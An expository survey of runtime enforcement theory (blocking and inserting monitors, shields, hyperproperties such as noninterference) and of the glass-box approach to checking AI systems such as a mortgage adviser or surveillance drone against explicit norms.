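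The same rule can meet these conditions in one system and fail them in another. In one example, a system that suffers a failure must undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. A second failure halfway through the undoing breaks the rule. A monitor that can block failures can enforce the rule by stopping the system before the second failure, but a monitor that can only observe failures, which is more realistic, cannot enforce it.

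Basin and colleagues also showed that a computer can check whether a policy described by a finite-state automaton is enforceable before anyone builds a monitor, although the check may take impractically long for large policies. When a policy passes, its description can be used to construct the monitor. No algorithm can perform the check for every policy described by an automaton with an unlimited stack as additional memory.

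Their monitor can stop a system but cannot insert actions. Khoury and Hallé treat blocking and inserting as separate powers, which gives four kinds of action:

| Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | opening a file |
| yes | no | sending an email |
| no | yes | a delay before the system handles a request |
| no | no | a tick of the clock |

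The monitor in Schneider's model can block any action but cannot insert any, while the one in Ligatti and colleagues' model can also insert any action.

A monitor that withholds actions and releases them later needs both powers, because it has to block an action when the program attempts it and insert the same action afterwards. The mortgage adviser's monitor can do this with decisions if it can store and send the letters, but not with applications, because it can neither prevent customers from applying nor apply on their behalf.

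### Monitors that must respond at once

Reactive systems respond continuously to their surroundings, and some cannot tolerate any delay. A pacemaker, for example, reads signals from the heart and has to respond at every step, so a monitor that halts it or delays its output could do more harm than the fault.

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, designed monitors for such programs. At each step, the monitor can edit the inputs before the program reads them and the outputs before they leave. It must produce exactly one input-output pair per step and cannot take back anything it has released.

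Their version of transparency, unlike the usual one, still applies after a violation. Even after correcting an earlier pair, the monitor must leave the next pair unchanged if it is acceptable given what the monitor has released so far.

They describe the requirement by a safety automaton, with one state q_v for "violated" and other states for the various situations in which the trace still complies. Pinisetty and colleagues proved that their monitor can enforce the property if and only if

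for every reachable state q other than q_v, some input-output pair (x, y) leads from q to a state other than q_v.

In other words, the monitor must always have at least one acceptable way to continue. Their example of a safety property that fails this test has three states. Every pair is acceptable at the first step and leads to the second state, where every pair leads to a violation. The monitor has to let the first pair through, and then it has nothing acceptable to release at the second step. A truncation automaton could enforce the same property by stopping the program after one step, so for this property, having to respond at every step is a greater limitation than only being able to halt.

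Treating each dead end as a violation in itself sometimes repairs such a property. If only one of several first steps leads to a dead end, the monitor can forbid that step. The repaired property is stricter than the original, because it also excludes traces that would have complied if the system had stopped in time. The three-state example cannot be repaired, because every first step leads to the dead end.

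Pinisetty and colleagues tested their method on pacemaker software connected to a simulated heart that produced faulty signals. The monitor prevented signals for the heart's upper and lower chambers from occurring at the same time, in both the pacemaker's inputs and its outputs. The monitor increased the average running time by 12%.

### Shields

A year earlier, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a related monitor for hardware, called a shield. A shield reads a system's inputs and outputs and replaces any output that would break a requirement. It should change the outputs as little as possible, because the system may have useful behaviour that the requirements do not cover. A program constructs the shield from the requirements without analysing the system, so the same shield works for any system with the same inputs and outputs.

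Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. There are three rules:

- the two roads never have a green light at the same time;
- both lights are red when an emergency vehicle is approaching;
- the green light never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both are red.

Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield could keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. Both corrections obey the rules, but turning both lights red is better because, if the controller gives the highway a green light at the next step, the shield can leave that output unchanged. If it had kept the farm road green, it would have had to intervene again. The tool produced a shield for these rules in a fraction of a second. This shield changes the output only at steps where the controller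 makes a mistake.

Other requirements may need a longer recovery, so Bloem and colleagues allow a shield to alter the output for up to k consecutive steps after a violation. If the controller makes another mistake during the recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the requirements but no longer tries to preserve the controller's output. Pinisetty and colleagues object that the shield may then ignore the controller. Bloem and colleagues assume that violations are rare, and also describe a variant without the fail-safe mode. This problem doesn't arise with the 30% rule, because a shield can correct each wrongful refusal in a single step.

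The tool constructs a shield by treating the task as a game in which, at each step, the environment chooses an input and then the shield chooses an output. The environment wins if the trace ever violates a requirement. The shield's winning region is the set of states from which it can prevent this forever, whatever inputs arrive. The shield has to intervene when the system is about to leave this region, even if no requirement has been broken yet, because waiting could leave the outcome dependent entirely on an input that the shield cannot change.

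Two requirements that are easy to enforce separately may therefore be impossible to enforce together. Suppose the bank adds a lending cap of $50 million to the 30% rule. A shield could enforce the 30% rule alone by granting every loan it covers, or the cap alone by refusing loans once the money runs out. But if enough customers covered by the 30% rule apply, the shield must eventually exceed the cap or refuse one of them, and refusing some of them earlier to save money would also break the 30% rule. So no shield can enforce both rules. A halting monitor could enforce both by stopping the adviser when the money runs out, but the next customer would get no answer.

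By contrast, the two rules pass the test of Pinisetty and colleagues, because their monitor may edit inputs. When the money runs out, the monitor could edit the next application so that the monthly payment exceeds 30% of the customer's income, and then refuse the loan. The edited trace would obey both rules, but the bank would have refused a customer whose real application qualified. The bank would have to raise the cap to treat that customer as the 30% rule requires, or keep the cap and apply the 30% rule only when it has money to lend.

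## Requirements that compare several runs, 2010 to 2025

A monitor that watches a single run cannot check a rule such as "the public output reveals nothing about the secret", because the run does not show what the program would have done with a different secret. Giving the monitor more ways to intervene does not provide that information.

### Two runs that together prove a leak

*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) gives the example of a very small program that receives a public number and a secret number and prints a public number.

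| Run | Public input | Secret input | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither run alone is evidence of a leak. A program that always prints 1 would produce run 1, and a program that always prints 0 would produce run 2, without using the secret. But a deterministic program that ignores the secret must print the same number in both runs, because the public input is the same. This program printed different numbers, so its output depends on the secret.

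The argument fails if the program can make random choices, since a program that prints the result of a coin toss could produce the same two runs without revealing anything. A policy called observational determinism forbids such randomness by requiring runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, so the table violates it whatever the cause. Probabilistic noninterference allows randomness but requires each public output to have the same probability whatever the secret is. Two runs then no longer prove a violation, and a monitor that sees only outputs would have to estimate the probabilities from many runs.

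### Hyperproperties and k-safety

The general theory comes from Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, which appeared in a journal in 2010. They represent a system by the set T of all the traces it can produce. Whereas a property permits or forbids single traces, a hyperproperty H is a set of permitted systems, and therefore a set of sets of traces:

T satisfies H ⇔ T itself belongs to H.

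Their main example is noninterference, a policy from Goguen and Meseguer under which the commands of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, in *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs*, write it as a comparison between any two input sequences I and I′, for which a deterministic program produces the outputs O and O′. If I|L is what remains of I after deleting everything secret, the policy is:

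if I|L = I′|L, then O|L = O′|L.

The two runs in the table violate this policy, and nothing the program does later, in those runs or in new ones, can repair the violation. Together they are the equivalent of a bad prefix, but they form a finite set of finite traces instead of a single one. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation contains an irreparable set of at most k traces. Ordinary safety is 1-safety, and noninterference for deterministic programs is 2-safety. For larger k, they consider a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The rule that the system must never output all k shares across its runs is k-safety. If each run reveals one share, an observer who sees only k − 1 runs cannot prove a violation.

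Claims about knowledge have a similar structure. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as knowing something if it is true in every run that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. A monitor can refute a claim that the agent knows something by finding one such run in which it is false.

Clarkson and Schneider proved that k-safety becomes ordinary safety if one runs k copies of the system side by side and treats their combined record as a single trace. For noninterference, a monitor watching two copies can check at each step that the public outputs agree as long as the public inputs do.

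Some hyperproperties are not k-safety for any k. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" has no irreparable violations, because enough fast runs can always bring the average down. Blocking some of a system's behaviour can also create a violation, which never happens with ordinary properties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily chooses to print 0, 1 or a secret bit. It can print either number whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. If a monitor blocked the arbitrary choices of 0 and 1, the system would always print the secret. This cannot happen with k-safety, because a system that satisfies a k-safety requirement still does so after losing some of its runs.

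### What counts as one run

The rule "similar applicants get the same decision" can mean that applications identical apart from the name get the same decision. If each application to the mortgage adviser is a separate run, this rule is a 2-safety hyperproperty. If the adviser's whole log is one trace, as in the morning's record that includes both A and B, the same rule is an ordinary safety property. Its bad prefixes are logs in which one customer gets a loan and another with a matching application does not. A monitor can enforce this version by storing the first decision on each distinct application, ignoring names, and repeating it for later applications that match.

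Researchers count different things as one trace. In *Gray-box runtime enforcement of hyperproperties* (Hsu, Oliveira da Costa and colleagues, 2025), each login session on a web page is a trace. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2024) note in *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* that the traces in a set can be different executions of a system or the contributions of different processes to one execution. Clarkson and Schneider's rule about average response time is a hyperproperty if the average is taken over all runs, but a property if it is taken within each run.

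The choice also depends on whether the system starts afresh with each customer. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset the system at any time and start a new run. But an adviser with a limited lending budget carries what is left of it from one customer to the next. It might refuse the second of two identical applicants only because the money has run out, and separate traces for the two applications would not show that reason.

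Treating the log as one trace makes the rule enforceable, but the monitor may need a lot of memory. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, compare two cases. If all runs must have the same output, the monitor can store the first run and compare every later one with it. If runs must have the same output only when their inputs agree, as in the rule for similar applicants, the monitor has to store an output for every input it has seen.

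The log version is also weaker, because it covers only people who have applied, whereas the hyperproperty covers every application the adviser could receive. An adviser that would treat men and women differently can pass the log version as long as no man and woman submit otherwise identical applications.

### Enforcement across parallel and successive runs

In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022), Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues designed monitors that correct a system's outputs to satisfy a hyperproperty. They point out that shutting the system down is a poor way to protect a secret, because the shutdown can reveal information about the secret. For example, if a monitor stops a program only when the secret is 1, anyone who notices the stop learns that the secret is 1.

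The rules have the form "for all runs π and π′, …" and are written in HyperLTL, a logic that can refer to several runs at once. As with a shield, the monitor plays a game against the environment. It intervenes when the system's next output would produce a losing prefix, meaning that no later choice of outputs could guarantee the rule for every possible future input.

In the parallel model, a fixed number n of runs take place side by side, as when a trusted third party manages several contract signings at once. The method has three steps:

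1. Combine the n runs into one trace, and replace the rule with an ordinary single-trace rule that covers every way of choosing π and π′ from the n runs.
2. Convert this rule into a game on a graph and compute the monitor's winning region.
3. Follow the actual runs through the graph. Let the system's outputs through while they stay in the winning region. If the next output would leave it, replace that output and choose all later ones too.

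Most of the computation happens before the system starts, and it grows triply exponentially with n. Coenen and colleagues tested the method on a protocol that decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. The rule was that swapping the roles of the processes should swap the results. Constructing and solving the game took 313 seconds for two runs, but with more than two runs the construction did not finish within two hours. Once the two-run game was solved, enforcing the rule on a pair of runs with 10,000 steps took about 0.15 seconds.

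In the sequential model, runs arrive one after another with no limit on their number, like mortgage customers. Coenen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every rule of the "for all runs" form, whether a monitor can enforce it in this model. They relied on an earlier result that no algorithm can determine, for every such rule φ, whether any program satisfies φ. Their proof adds to φ the requirement that two runs have the same outputs for as long as they have the same inputs. A monitor enforcing both must always respond to the same inputs in the same way, so it gains nothing by remembering earlier runs and is in effect a fixed program that satisfies φ. An algorithm that could recognise enforceable rules could therefore also determine whether such a program exists, which the earlier result rules out.

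This theorem rules out a general test, but particular rules may still be easy to enforce. Enforcing the rule for similar applicants, for example, requires only a table of past decisions. Coenen and colleagues offer a general method with a weaker guarantee. Their monitor makes the current run consistent with all earlier ones, but does not ensure that an acceptable outcome will exist for the next run.

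Suppose a bank has two rules. Customers with the same income must get the same decision, and customers with a hardship certificate must get a loan. The adviser refuses a customer who earns $4,000 a month and has no certificate. This breaks neither rule, so a monitor that considers only the current run allows it. The next customer also earns $4,000 but has a certificate, and now either decision breaks a rule. A monitor that considered all possible future customers would avoid this problem, but only by giving everyone a loan, because after any refusal, a customer with the same income and a certificate could apply.

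Those extra loans may be unnecessary. If only people who earn less than $2,000 can get a certificate, refusing someone who earns $4,000 can never cause a conflict, but a monitor without this information has to treat a conflict as possible. Hsu and colleagues criticise the method of Coenen and colleagues because it does not guarantee precision, the property that the monitor leaves a correct system unchanged. Coenen and colleagues prove a form of transparency, but it protects only prefixes that are not losing. A system can produce a losing prefix and still never break the rule if the inputs that would lead to a violation never arrive.

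Even the weaker guarantee takes a lot of computation, because the monitor has to construct a new game after each run. If every violation of the rule shows up in finite time, the monitor can reuse much of the previous game.

### Applicants who never applied

The question of whether a bank would still have refused an applicant if she had been a man has the same form as noninterference, with sex as the secret. It can be answered from the log only if a man submitted an otherwise identical application. Such a match becomes less likely as applications contain more information.

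Chalupa and colleagues measured a similar effect with a simulated robot that moved across a grid to a secret target. An observer could see the list of areas the robot had to pass through and which area it was in at each step, but not its exact position. The robot leaked information if two runs with the same list took visibly different routes. A monitor that could only observe runs as they occurred often needed hundreds to find such a pair. When the list contained more than nine areas, it found none within the limit of 2,048 runs. A monitor that could generate additional runs with the same list typically found the leak after observing one or two runs.

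If the bank has a copy of the adviser, it can do the same by resubmitting the woman's application with only the entry for sex changed and comparing the two decisions. Ngo and colleagues developed a general method of this kind for deterministic programs that finish responding to each input before they receive the next. The monitor runs extra copies of the program on altered inputs and never inspects the code, so it still uses only inputs and outputs, including those from the extra runs.

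If the two decisions differ, the monitor must still choose which one to send. Secure multi-execution, as Hsu and colleagues describe it, avoids this choice. It runs one copy of the program with a default value in place of the secret and takes all public outputs from that copy. In the adviser example, the monitor would enter the same default sex on every application and send the resulting decision. If the decision letter is the adviser's only output, one copy is enough, so the monitor can overwrite the applicant's sex before the adviser reads the application.

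The decision then cannot depend on the entry for sex, and an adviser that already ignored this entry makes the same decisions as before. However, the monitor leaves the applicant's first name and job title unchanged, and the adviser may be able to infer the applicant's sex from these, so the guarantee covers only the entry itself.

Rerunning the adviser also requires a copy in the same state as the original. If a vendor offers only a live service that learns from the applications it receives, each test application may affect its decisions about later customers. If the service makes random choices, two different decisions do not prove that sex caused the difference.

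Some k-safety policies cannot be enforced even with a perfect copy, because no algorithm can determine whether a violation has become inevitable. In an example from Ngo and colleagues, a program must output the successive steps of a calculation forever. It will break this rule if it starts a calculation that eventually ends, but no general method can determine in advance whether a calculation will end. Ngo and colleagues therefore limit their method to policies for which an algorithm can determine whether the observed runs already rule out compliance.

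### Requirements that another run exists

Suppose a refusal letter must not reveal that a customer has a medical condition. One way to state this precisely is to require that, for every refused customer with the condition, some possible customer without it would get the same letter. Security researchers call this kind of requirement opacity.

A monitor that only observes actual customers can never reach a verdict on this rule. It cannot report a violation, because a matching customer may apply later, and it cannot confirm compliance, because the next refusal may have no match.

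Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, proved a general theorem about such rules. Take any rule of the form "for every run there is a run that matches it at every step". Observation alone can never settle it if and only if two conditions hold:

- some event does not match itself;
- every event has some possible match.

If every event matched itself, each run would be its own match and the rule would always hold. If some event had no possible match, a single occurrence of it would prove a violation. When some event does not match itself but every event has a possible match, the rule could still hold or be violated, whatever the monitor has observed so far.

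Rerunning the adviser on altered applications solves part of this problem. If the bank finds that a customer without the condition would get the same letter, the rule holds for that letter. If it finds no such customer, a match may still exist among the applications it did not try.

Chalupa and colleagues use the term "constructed traces" for runs that a monitor produces for comparison. For opacity, a matching constructed trace is conclusive only if the real system could produce it, and the absence of a match is conclusive only if the monitor has accounted for every run the system could produce. When there are too many possible inputs to try, the monitor usually needs some information about the program.

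They tested this on generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two runs there is a third with the public behaviour of one and the secret inputs of the other. The test used 30 programs in C or C++, with 200 recorded runs of each. A monitor that searched for the third run only among the recorded ones wrongly reported violations in several programs. Another monitor used symbolic execution, which explores a program's possible paths with symbols in place of specific inputs. It found the missing runs and correctly reported that these programs complied, but it needed access to their code.

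A monitor can construct some other traces from the log alone. For example, when several processes add and remove items from a shared queue at the same time, a common requirement is that the results be consistent with the operations having happened one at a time in some order. The monitor can list the possible orders from the operations it has observed, because the rule does not require the system to have executed them in any of those orders.

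Stucki and colleagues combine observation with partial knowledge of the program, which they call gray-box monitoring. They apply it to data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that a program should collect only the data it uses. Suppose the bank asks for customers' exact ages. To show that the adviser does not need to distinguish 41 from 42, a monitor must establish that both ages lead to the same decision whatever else the application contains. It can take the two ages from actual applications, but it has to analyse the adviser's code to cover everything else an application could contain. If the analysis is not precise enough, the verdict is inconclusive.

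Knowledge of the program can also make enforcement less disruptive. Hsu and colleagues note that a monitor without this knowledge can enforce noninterference by forcing the same public output in every run, for example by refusing every customer.

Hsu and colleagues instead construct monitors from a full or partial model of the program. One example is a login page that loads advertisements from another site, which could redirect users' details to an attacker. The bank or shop running the page may have no list of trusted addresses, so the rule is that any address the page uses must also occur in some run without advertisements. The monitors increased running time by 3.5% to 28%. The method can enforce rules that require another run to exist, which the method of Coenen and colleagues does not cover, but it cannot work from inputs and outputs alone.

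## The glass-box proposal of 2019

Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed governing AI systems as societies govern opaque organisations, by checking their conduct against explicit rules. This makes very different systems comparable. A bank that replaces hand-written lending rules with a neural network can hold both to the same norms, and a regulator can do the same with the AI advisers of two rival banks. The norms still apply after a vendor retrains the network, because they don't refer to anything inside it. A regulator can also check one system against two interpretations of the same value, such as American and European views of what counts as fair use of data.

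The proposal has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into requirements on inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, they monitor, simulate or formally verify the system to check whether it meets those requirements.

### From privacy to a list of permitted data

Suppose the bank wants its mortgage adviser to respect privacy, but also wants to know more about its customers than their current income. A couple may earn enough for a loan today but be expecting a child and planning to work part-time, which could reduce their income to 75% of what it is now. The couple can answer that their plans are private and that a lot could change before the birth. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest a compromise in which customers give the bank only the information they already give to the tax agency.

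The interpretation stage arranges the result as a hierarchy. The last row here is one way to turn the requirement into a test.

| Level | Content | Link to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Value | privacy | |
| Norm | customers reveal only personal information that the tax agency also has | counts as respecting privacy, from the customer's point of view |
| Requirement | only this type of data enters the adviser | exists for the sake of the norm |
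| Test | every field in the application is on a list of permitted fields | shows whether the adviser's input meets the requirement |

The link between norm and value has the form "X counts as Y in context C", which the philosopher John Searle used to describe how institutions create facts. The "for the sake of" link runs up the hierarchy and records a purpose. A new employee can use the hierarchy to find out why the application form has no question about pregnancy.

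*From human regulations to regulated software agents' behavior* (Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and colleagues, 2007) explains why software needs this translation. Lawmakers deliberately write rules in abstract terms so that one text covers many cases and lasts a long time, but a program needs terms with a fixed meaning. If a rule restricts the personal data in a transplant database, for example, somebody has to establish that a patient's age counts as personal data there. The paper also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars, though people can argue about roller skates. An institution that wants to automate such a rule has to choose one interpretation for its own purposes.

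In slides on the logic of counts-as, Grossi uses the example of a tribe in which eating the chief's food counts as being "tû-tû". The formal definition is short:

X counts as Y in context C ⇔ in every situation belonging to C, if X holds, then Y holds.

Eating the same food outside the tribe has no such consequence. Likewise, the tax-agency norm may express privacy for mortgage customers but not for hospital patients.

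The requirement in the table is a safety property, because once a forbidden piece of data has reached the adviser, nothing later can undo that. A monitor between the application form and the adviser can enforce it by deleting any field that is not on the list. The other half of the compromise, that customers must provide everything they give to the tax agency, would be harder to enforce, because the monitor would need the customer's tax file to check it. A free-text box on the form would also be a problem, since a customer might mention the pregnancy there.

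### From observations back to values

*The Glass Box Approach* (Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2019) expressed the hierarchy in formal logic. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) summarises how it works. Observations determine whether certain basic statements are true, and these statements determine which concrete norms the system has followed. The counts-as rules then link those norms to more abstract norms and finally to values, separately for each context.

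For example, suppose an application contains a customer's income and marital status, and the tax agency has both. One bank uses the tax-agency norm, while a stricter bank permits only income.

1. The monitor observes two items of data, income and marital status.
2. Under the first bank's interpretation, both items are on the list, so the adviser has followed the norm and respects privacy.
3. Under the second bank's interpretation, marital status is not on the list, so the adviser has broken the norm.

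The adviser may still respect privacy under the second interpretation, because "X counts as Y" makes X sufficient for Y, and something else might be sufficient too. The second bank can report a violation of the value only if it also holds that nothing else counts as respecting privacy.

The logic is simple once the basic statements have truth values, but assigning those values can be difficult. *Auditing the Moral Bounds of AI Systems*, a thesis that implements the observation stage, identifies translating input-output pairs into logical statements as a central challenge. It tested the fairness of a classifier that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. A list of permitted fields was no use in this case. The implementation combined Bayesian statistical models with propositional logic and formal argumentation, giving up some of the framework's generality to do so. It also let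 a human supervisor intervene when the classifier fell outside the bounds.

### Two conditions for an enforceable norm

Aler Tubella and colleagues take two conditions for enforceable norms from the 2007 paper. A norm must be verifiable, meaning that a machine can check it given enough time and resources. The check must also be tractable, meaning that the machine can do it at any moment, quickly and using few resources.

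Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a privacy norm that police officers should not have more sensitive information than an investigation needs. Software cannot easily determine what an investigation needs, but the police could require officers to state how each request contributes to a case. Software could then check some requests, and people could review the rest. Other norms become easy to check with an added mechanism, such as a clock that signals when a deadline passes. If a check is possible but slow, the institution can run it periodically or at random.

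Verifiability resembles enforcement theory's requirement that an algorithm be able to test any finite trace. Tractability goes further than the classic theorems, which require an algorithm to exist but don't limit how long it takes. A norm can be easy to build into a system and still fail this condition. Aler Tubella and colleagues mention a neural network trained on a bank's past decisions, which may make it treat similar cases alike. Checking that its decisions never deviate from those in similar cases by more than a certain percentage is much harder.

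Meeting the two conditions does not ensure that a monitor can prevent violations. For example, the fourteen-day deadline meets both once the monitor has a clock, but a monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce it. In enforcement theory, prevention also depends on whether each violation can be detected from a finite prefix of the system's execution, and whether the monitor controls an action that would avert it.

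The difference comes partly from what "enforce" means. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues distinguish preventing unwanted behaviour from detecting violations and reacting to them. They think prevention requires full control over an agent, with the constraints programmed into its beliefs and goals. Since they treat outside agents as black boxes, they choose detection, followed by sanctions and repairs. Enforcement theory shows that control over the adviser's outgoing letters can be enough for prevention.

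Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) warn in *Contestable Black Boxes* that checking every decision to prevent violations could slow a system considerably and may require information about the outside world. They suggest that an organisation might prefer to check only the decisions that people contest, and accept sanctions for any violations it finds. This suits refused loans better than privacy breaches, because customers know when they have been refused a loan but may never find out that their data was improperly shared.

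### What the guarantee depends on

In their abstract, Aler Tubella and colleagues write that if a system's inputs and outputs stay within the box, "we can guarantee that the system adheres to the value". Their account of the observation stage is more cautious. There, checking the requirements means that compliance with the value is "approximated". The two statements are compatible if the guarantee is conditional. For the privacy norm, the argument is:

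1. Only data on the list enter the adviser.
2. In context C, admitting only those data counts as respecting privacy.
3. The adviser is operating in context C.
4. Therefore, the adviser respects privacy in context C.

A monitor can check premise 1, and can even make it true by deleting any events that would violate it. But no monitor can determine whether premise 2 is true, because premise 2 is not a claim about the trace. Suppose banks in two countries use the same adviser and record exactly the same events. In one country, anybody can look up anybody's tax return and nobody minds if a bank does so, which makes premise 2 plausible. In the other, tax returns list medical expenses and people regard them as confidential, so premise 2 is doubtful. A monitor's verdict depends only on the trace, so it must be the same in both countries.

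Recording more events does not solve this. The bank could add customers' complaints to the trace and have the monitor count them. But the bank would need another rule to decide whether fifty complaints show that the norm fails to protect privacy, and the monitor cannot verify that rule either.

Premise 2 can be false even if the adviser follows every norm. The requirement restricts what data the adviser receives, but not what the bank does with it. If the bank sold its customers' incomes to advertisers, the monitor would still report full compliance. The bank could add a norm against selling data, but people could still question whether the two norms are enough. The answer may also change over time. Umeå University's *AI Glass Box*, a research project that ran from 2019 to 2024, aimed to monitor systems against a "continuously evolving societal optimum". A monitor with last year's norms would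 not detect that people's expectations had changed.

A bank could make premise 2 true by definition. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, in *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules*, distinguish three readings of counts-as statements. The weakest merely classifies things within a context, and the strongest is a constitutive rule, which helps to define a practice, as the rules of chess define checkmate. The bank could declare in this stronger sense that "privacy" means admitting only the data on its list. The guarantee would then be secure, but it would cover only privacy as the bank defines it, and a customer who means something else by the word would gain nothing from it.

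### Why write the interpretation down

The best defence of the glass box is that a bank without explicit norms still has an interpretation of privacy. Someone chose what information the bank requests on its application form, but customers can't see the reasons. Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that people who know exactly how a bank interprets a value can decide how far to trust its system. They do not claim that the tax-agency norm is the best one. Customers who think it demands too much could look for a bank that asks for less, although that bank might lend more cautiously because it knows less about the risk.

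*Contestable Black Boxes* develops this into a "compliance contract", a formal list of norms that people can use to check a disputed decision. Its example is Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa initially told the German competition authority that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The authority replied that this made no difference, but it cleared the airline, partly because prices in each booking tier were comparable with those of earlier years.

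A program cannot check "comparable" until somebody defines it. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that a tier's price range stay within 30% of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years. If the regulator approves such a norm, the airline can answer a complaint by showing that it complied. An authority can thus settle a counts-as premise for legal purposes, and anyone who considers 30% too generous can dispute that specific figure.

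The procedure is less useful to people who object to the norm itself. When a customer contests a decision, the organisation checks whether the system followed the contract, not whether the contract was good. The contract's merits are discussed earlier, during negotiation, when the organisation consults users and regulators "where possible". To re-examine a decision, the organisation also needs records of the inputs, the relevant circumstances and the version of the system that made it. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such records may itself conflict with data protection. Rerunning the decision under a monitor would avoid some of this record-keeping, but would reveal only certain violations.

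### Obligations that people can break and make good

Even if a norm captures its value, some logicians doubt that a property of traces can express it. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that obligations differ from other constraints because people can violate them, and can sometimes compensate for the violation. He illustrates this with a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law:

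- nobody may collect personal information without a court order;
- destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence;
- nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. It has a defence for collecting the personal information but never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was a violation with no defence.

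Governatori tries to express the act in linear temporal logic, a standard language for properties of traces. In this logic Gp means that p is true from now on, and Fp means that p is true at some point. He uses G for prohibitions and, provisionally, F for permissions. If A stands for collecting personal information and D for collecting medical information, the permission in the last rule becomes

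FA → FD.

If the organisation collects personal information illegally, it has still collected the information at some point, so FA is true and FD follows. Under this translation, FD means that the organisation may collect medical information, so it has gained a permission by breaking the law.

Alechina and Dastani (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that this is a problem with the translation, not the logic. FA means that something happens, not that it is allowed. One can instead describe compliant traces directly, as those in which any personal information collected without a court order is destroyed before anyone accesses it, and nobody collects medical information without a court order. This description classifies the organisation correctly. It also fits enforcement theory, because accessing the illegally collected personal information completes a bad prefix,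 but until then the organisation can still repair the violation.

Governatori's point about compensation still holds despite the reply. He regards a compensated violation as legal but less ideal than no violation, and a single property can't capture that difference because it only divides traces into compliant and non-compliant. Capturing it takes two properties, one that accepts only traces without violations and another that also accepts traces whose violations were compensated. The monitor's designer has to choose which one to enforce.

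*Beyond the Digital Judge* raises a related objection, pointing out that breaking the law is sometimes desirable and that a system unable to understand the reasons will treat all breaches alike. A bank employee might give a customer's address to an ambulance crew despite a rule against sharing it. A monitor that blocked the message would be enforcing the rule correctly but against the customer's interests. The bank could add exceptions for emergencies, but only for the kinds it had anticipated.

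### Surveillance drones

*Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) criticises the glass box for focusing on measurable requirements, which limits it to technical compliance even though AI systems operate among people and institutions. Verdiesen and colleagues had already partly addressed this criticism in 2021, when they applied the approach to military surveillance drones, using norms that apply to the operators as well as the drone.

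Verdiesen and colleagues describe an unarmed drone that flies over an area to gather intelligence. They assume that operators have no contact with it during the flight, perhaps because of electronic warfare, so people can make checks only before take-off and after landing. The drone must stay within its area of operations, keep out of restricted zones and avoid places with an electronic warfare threat. They took these norms from existing practice at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, so they did not work through the top of the hierarchy, where people decide which values matter and what they mean.

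They modelled the procedure as a coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between states as the process advances. Before a flight, planners check the map, the weather and the zone boundaries. If the map is missing, for instance, the process loops back until they have one. The mission then needs approval before anyone can request a drone. After landing, a person compares the actual flight path with the norms and notes any violations in a debriefing report, which can inform the next mission.

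Verdiesen and colleagues write that such a process can guarantee human oversight. It can prevent violations in the steps before take-off, because the procedure controls whether the drone leaves the ground. It can detect flight-path violations only after the flight because, as they acknowledge, nobody can observe a violation or intervene while the drone is in the air. Detection also depends on an accurate record of the flight, which may be unavailable if the drone never returns.

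The guarantee again depends on a counts-as premise, here that approving missions and writing debriefing reports counts as human oversight. An officer who approved every mission without reading the plan would satisfy the model. Verdiesen and colleagues describe their model as a toy example that needs expert evaluation, and they were setting up a panel to identify the values they had skipped. Verdiesen later turned to armed systems in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). For these systems, a check after landing would come too late to prevent an unlawful strike.

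## The mortgage norms tested one by one

The classification below applies the theorems of enforcement theory to the mortgage norms of Aler Tubella and colleagues, who do not themselves classify the norms by what a monitor could enforce. It also covers two more norms that customers would probably want, that every applicant gets an answer and that every refusal includes a reason.

### Norms on a single input or output

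The tax-agency norm, which bars the adviser from reading any data that the tax agency does not hold, is a safety property. A monitor can enforce it by deleting each forbidden item before the adviser reads it, but only if it checks every route by which data reaches the adviser. If the adviser also looks up customers' card payments in the bank's own records, the monitor must filter those inputs too, because a payment to a maternity shop could reveal a pregnancy that the application form left out. Khoury and Hallé make the same point about "no send after read", which a monitor can enforce only if it controls every action that might break the rule.

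*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on the European Union's data protection law, describes a way to cover such routes. The system always requests permission from the monitor before it processes an item of data, so the monitor can prevent the data's use as well as its collection. A bank that builds its own adviser can design it this way, but a vendor's closed adviser may not send these requests.

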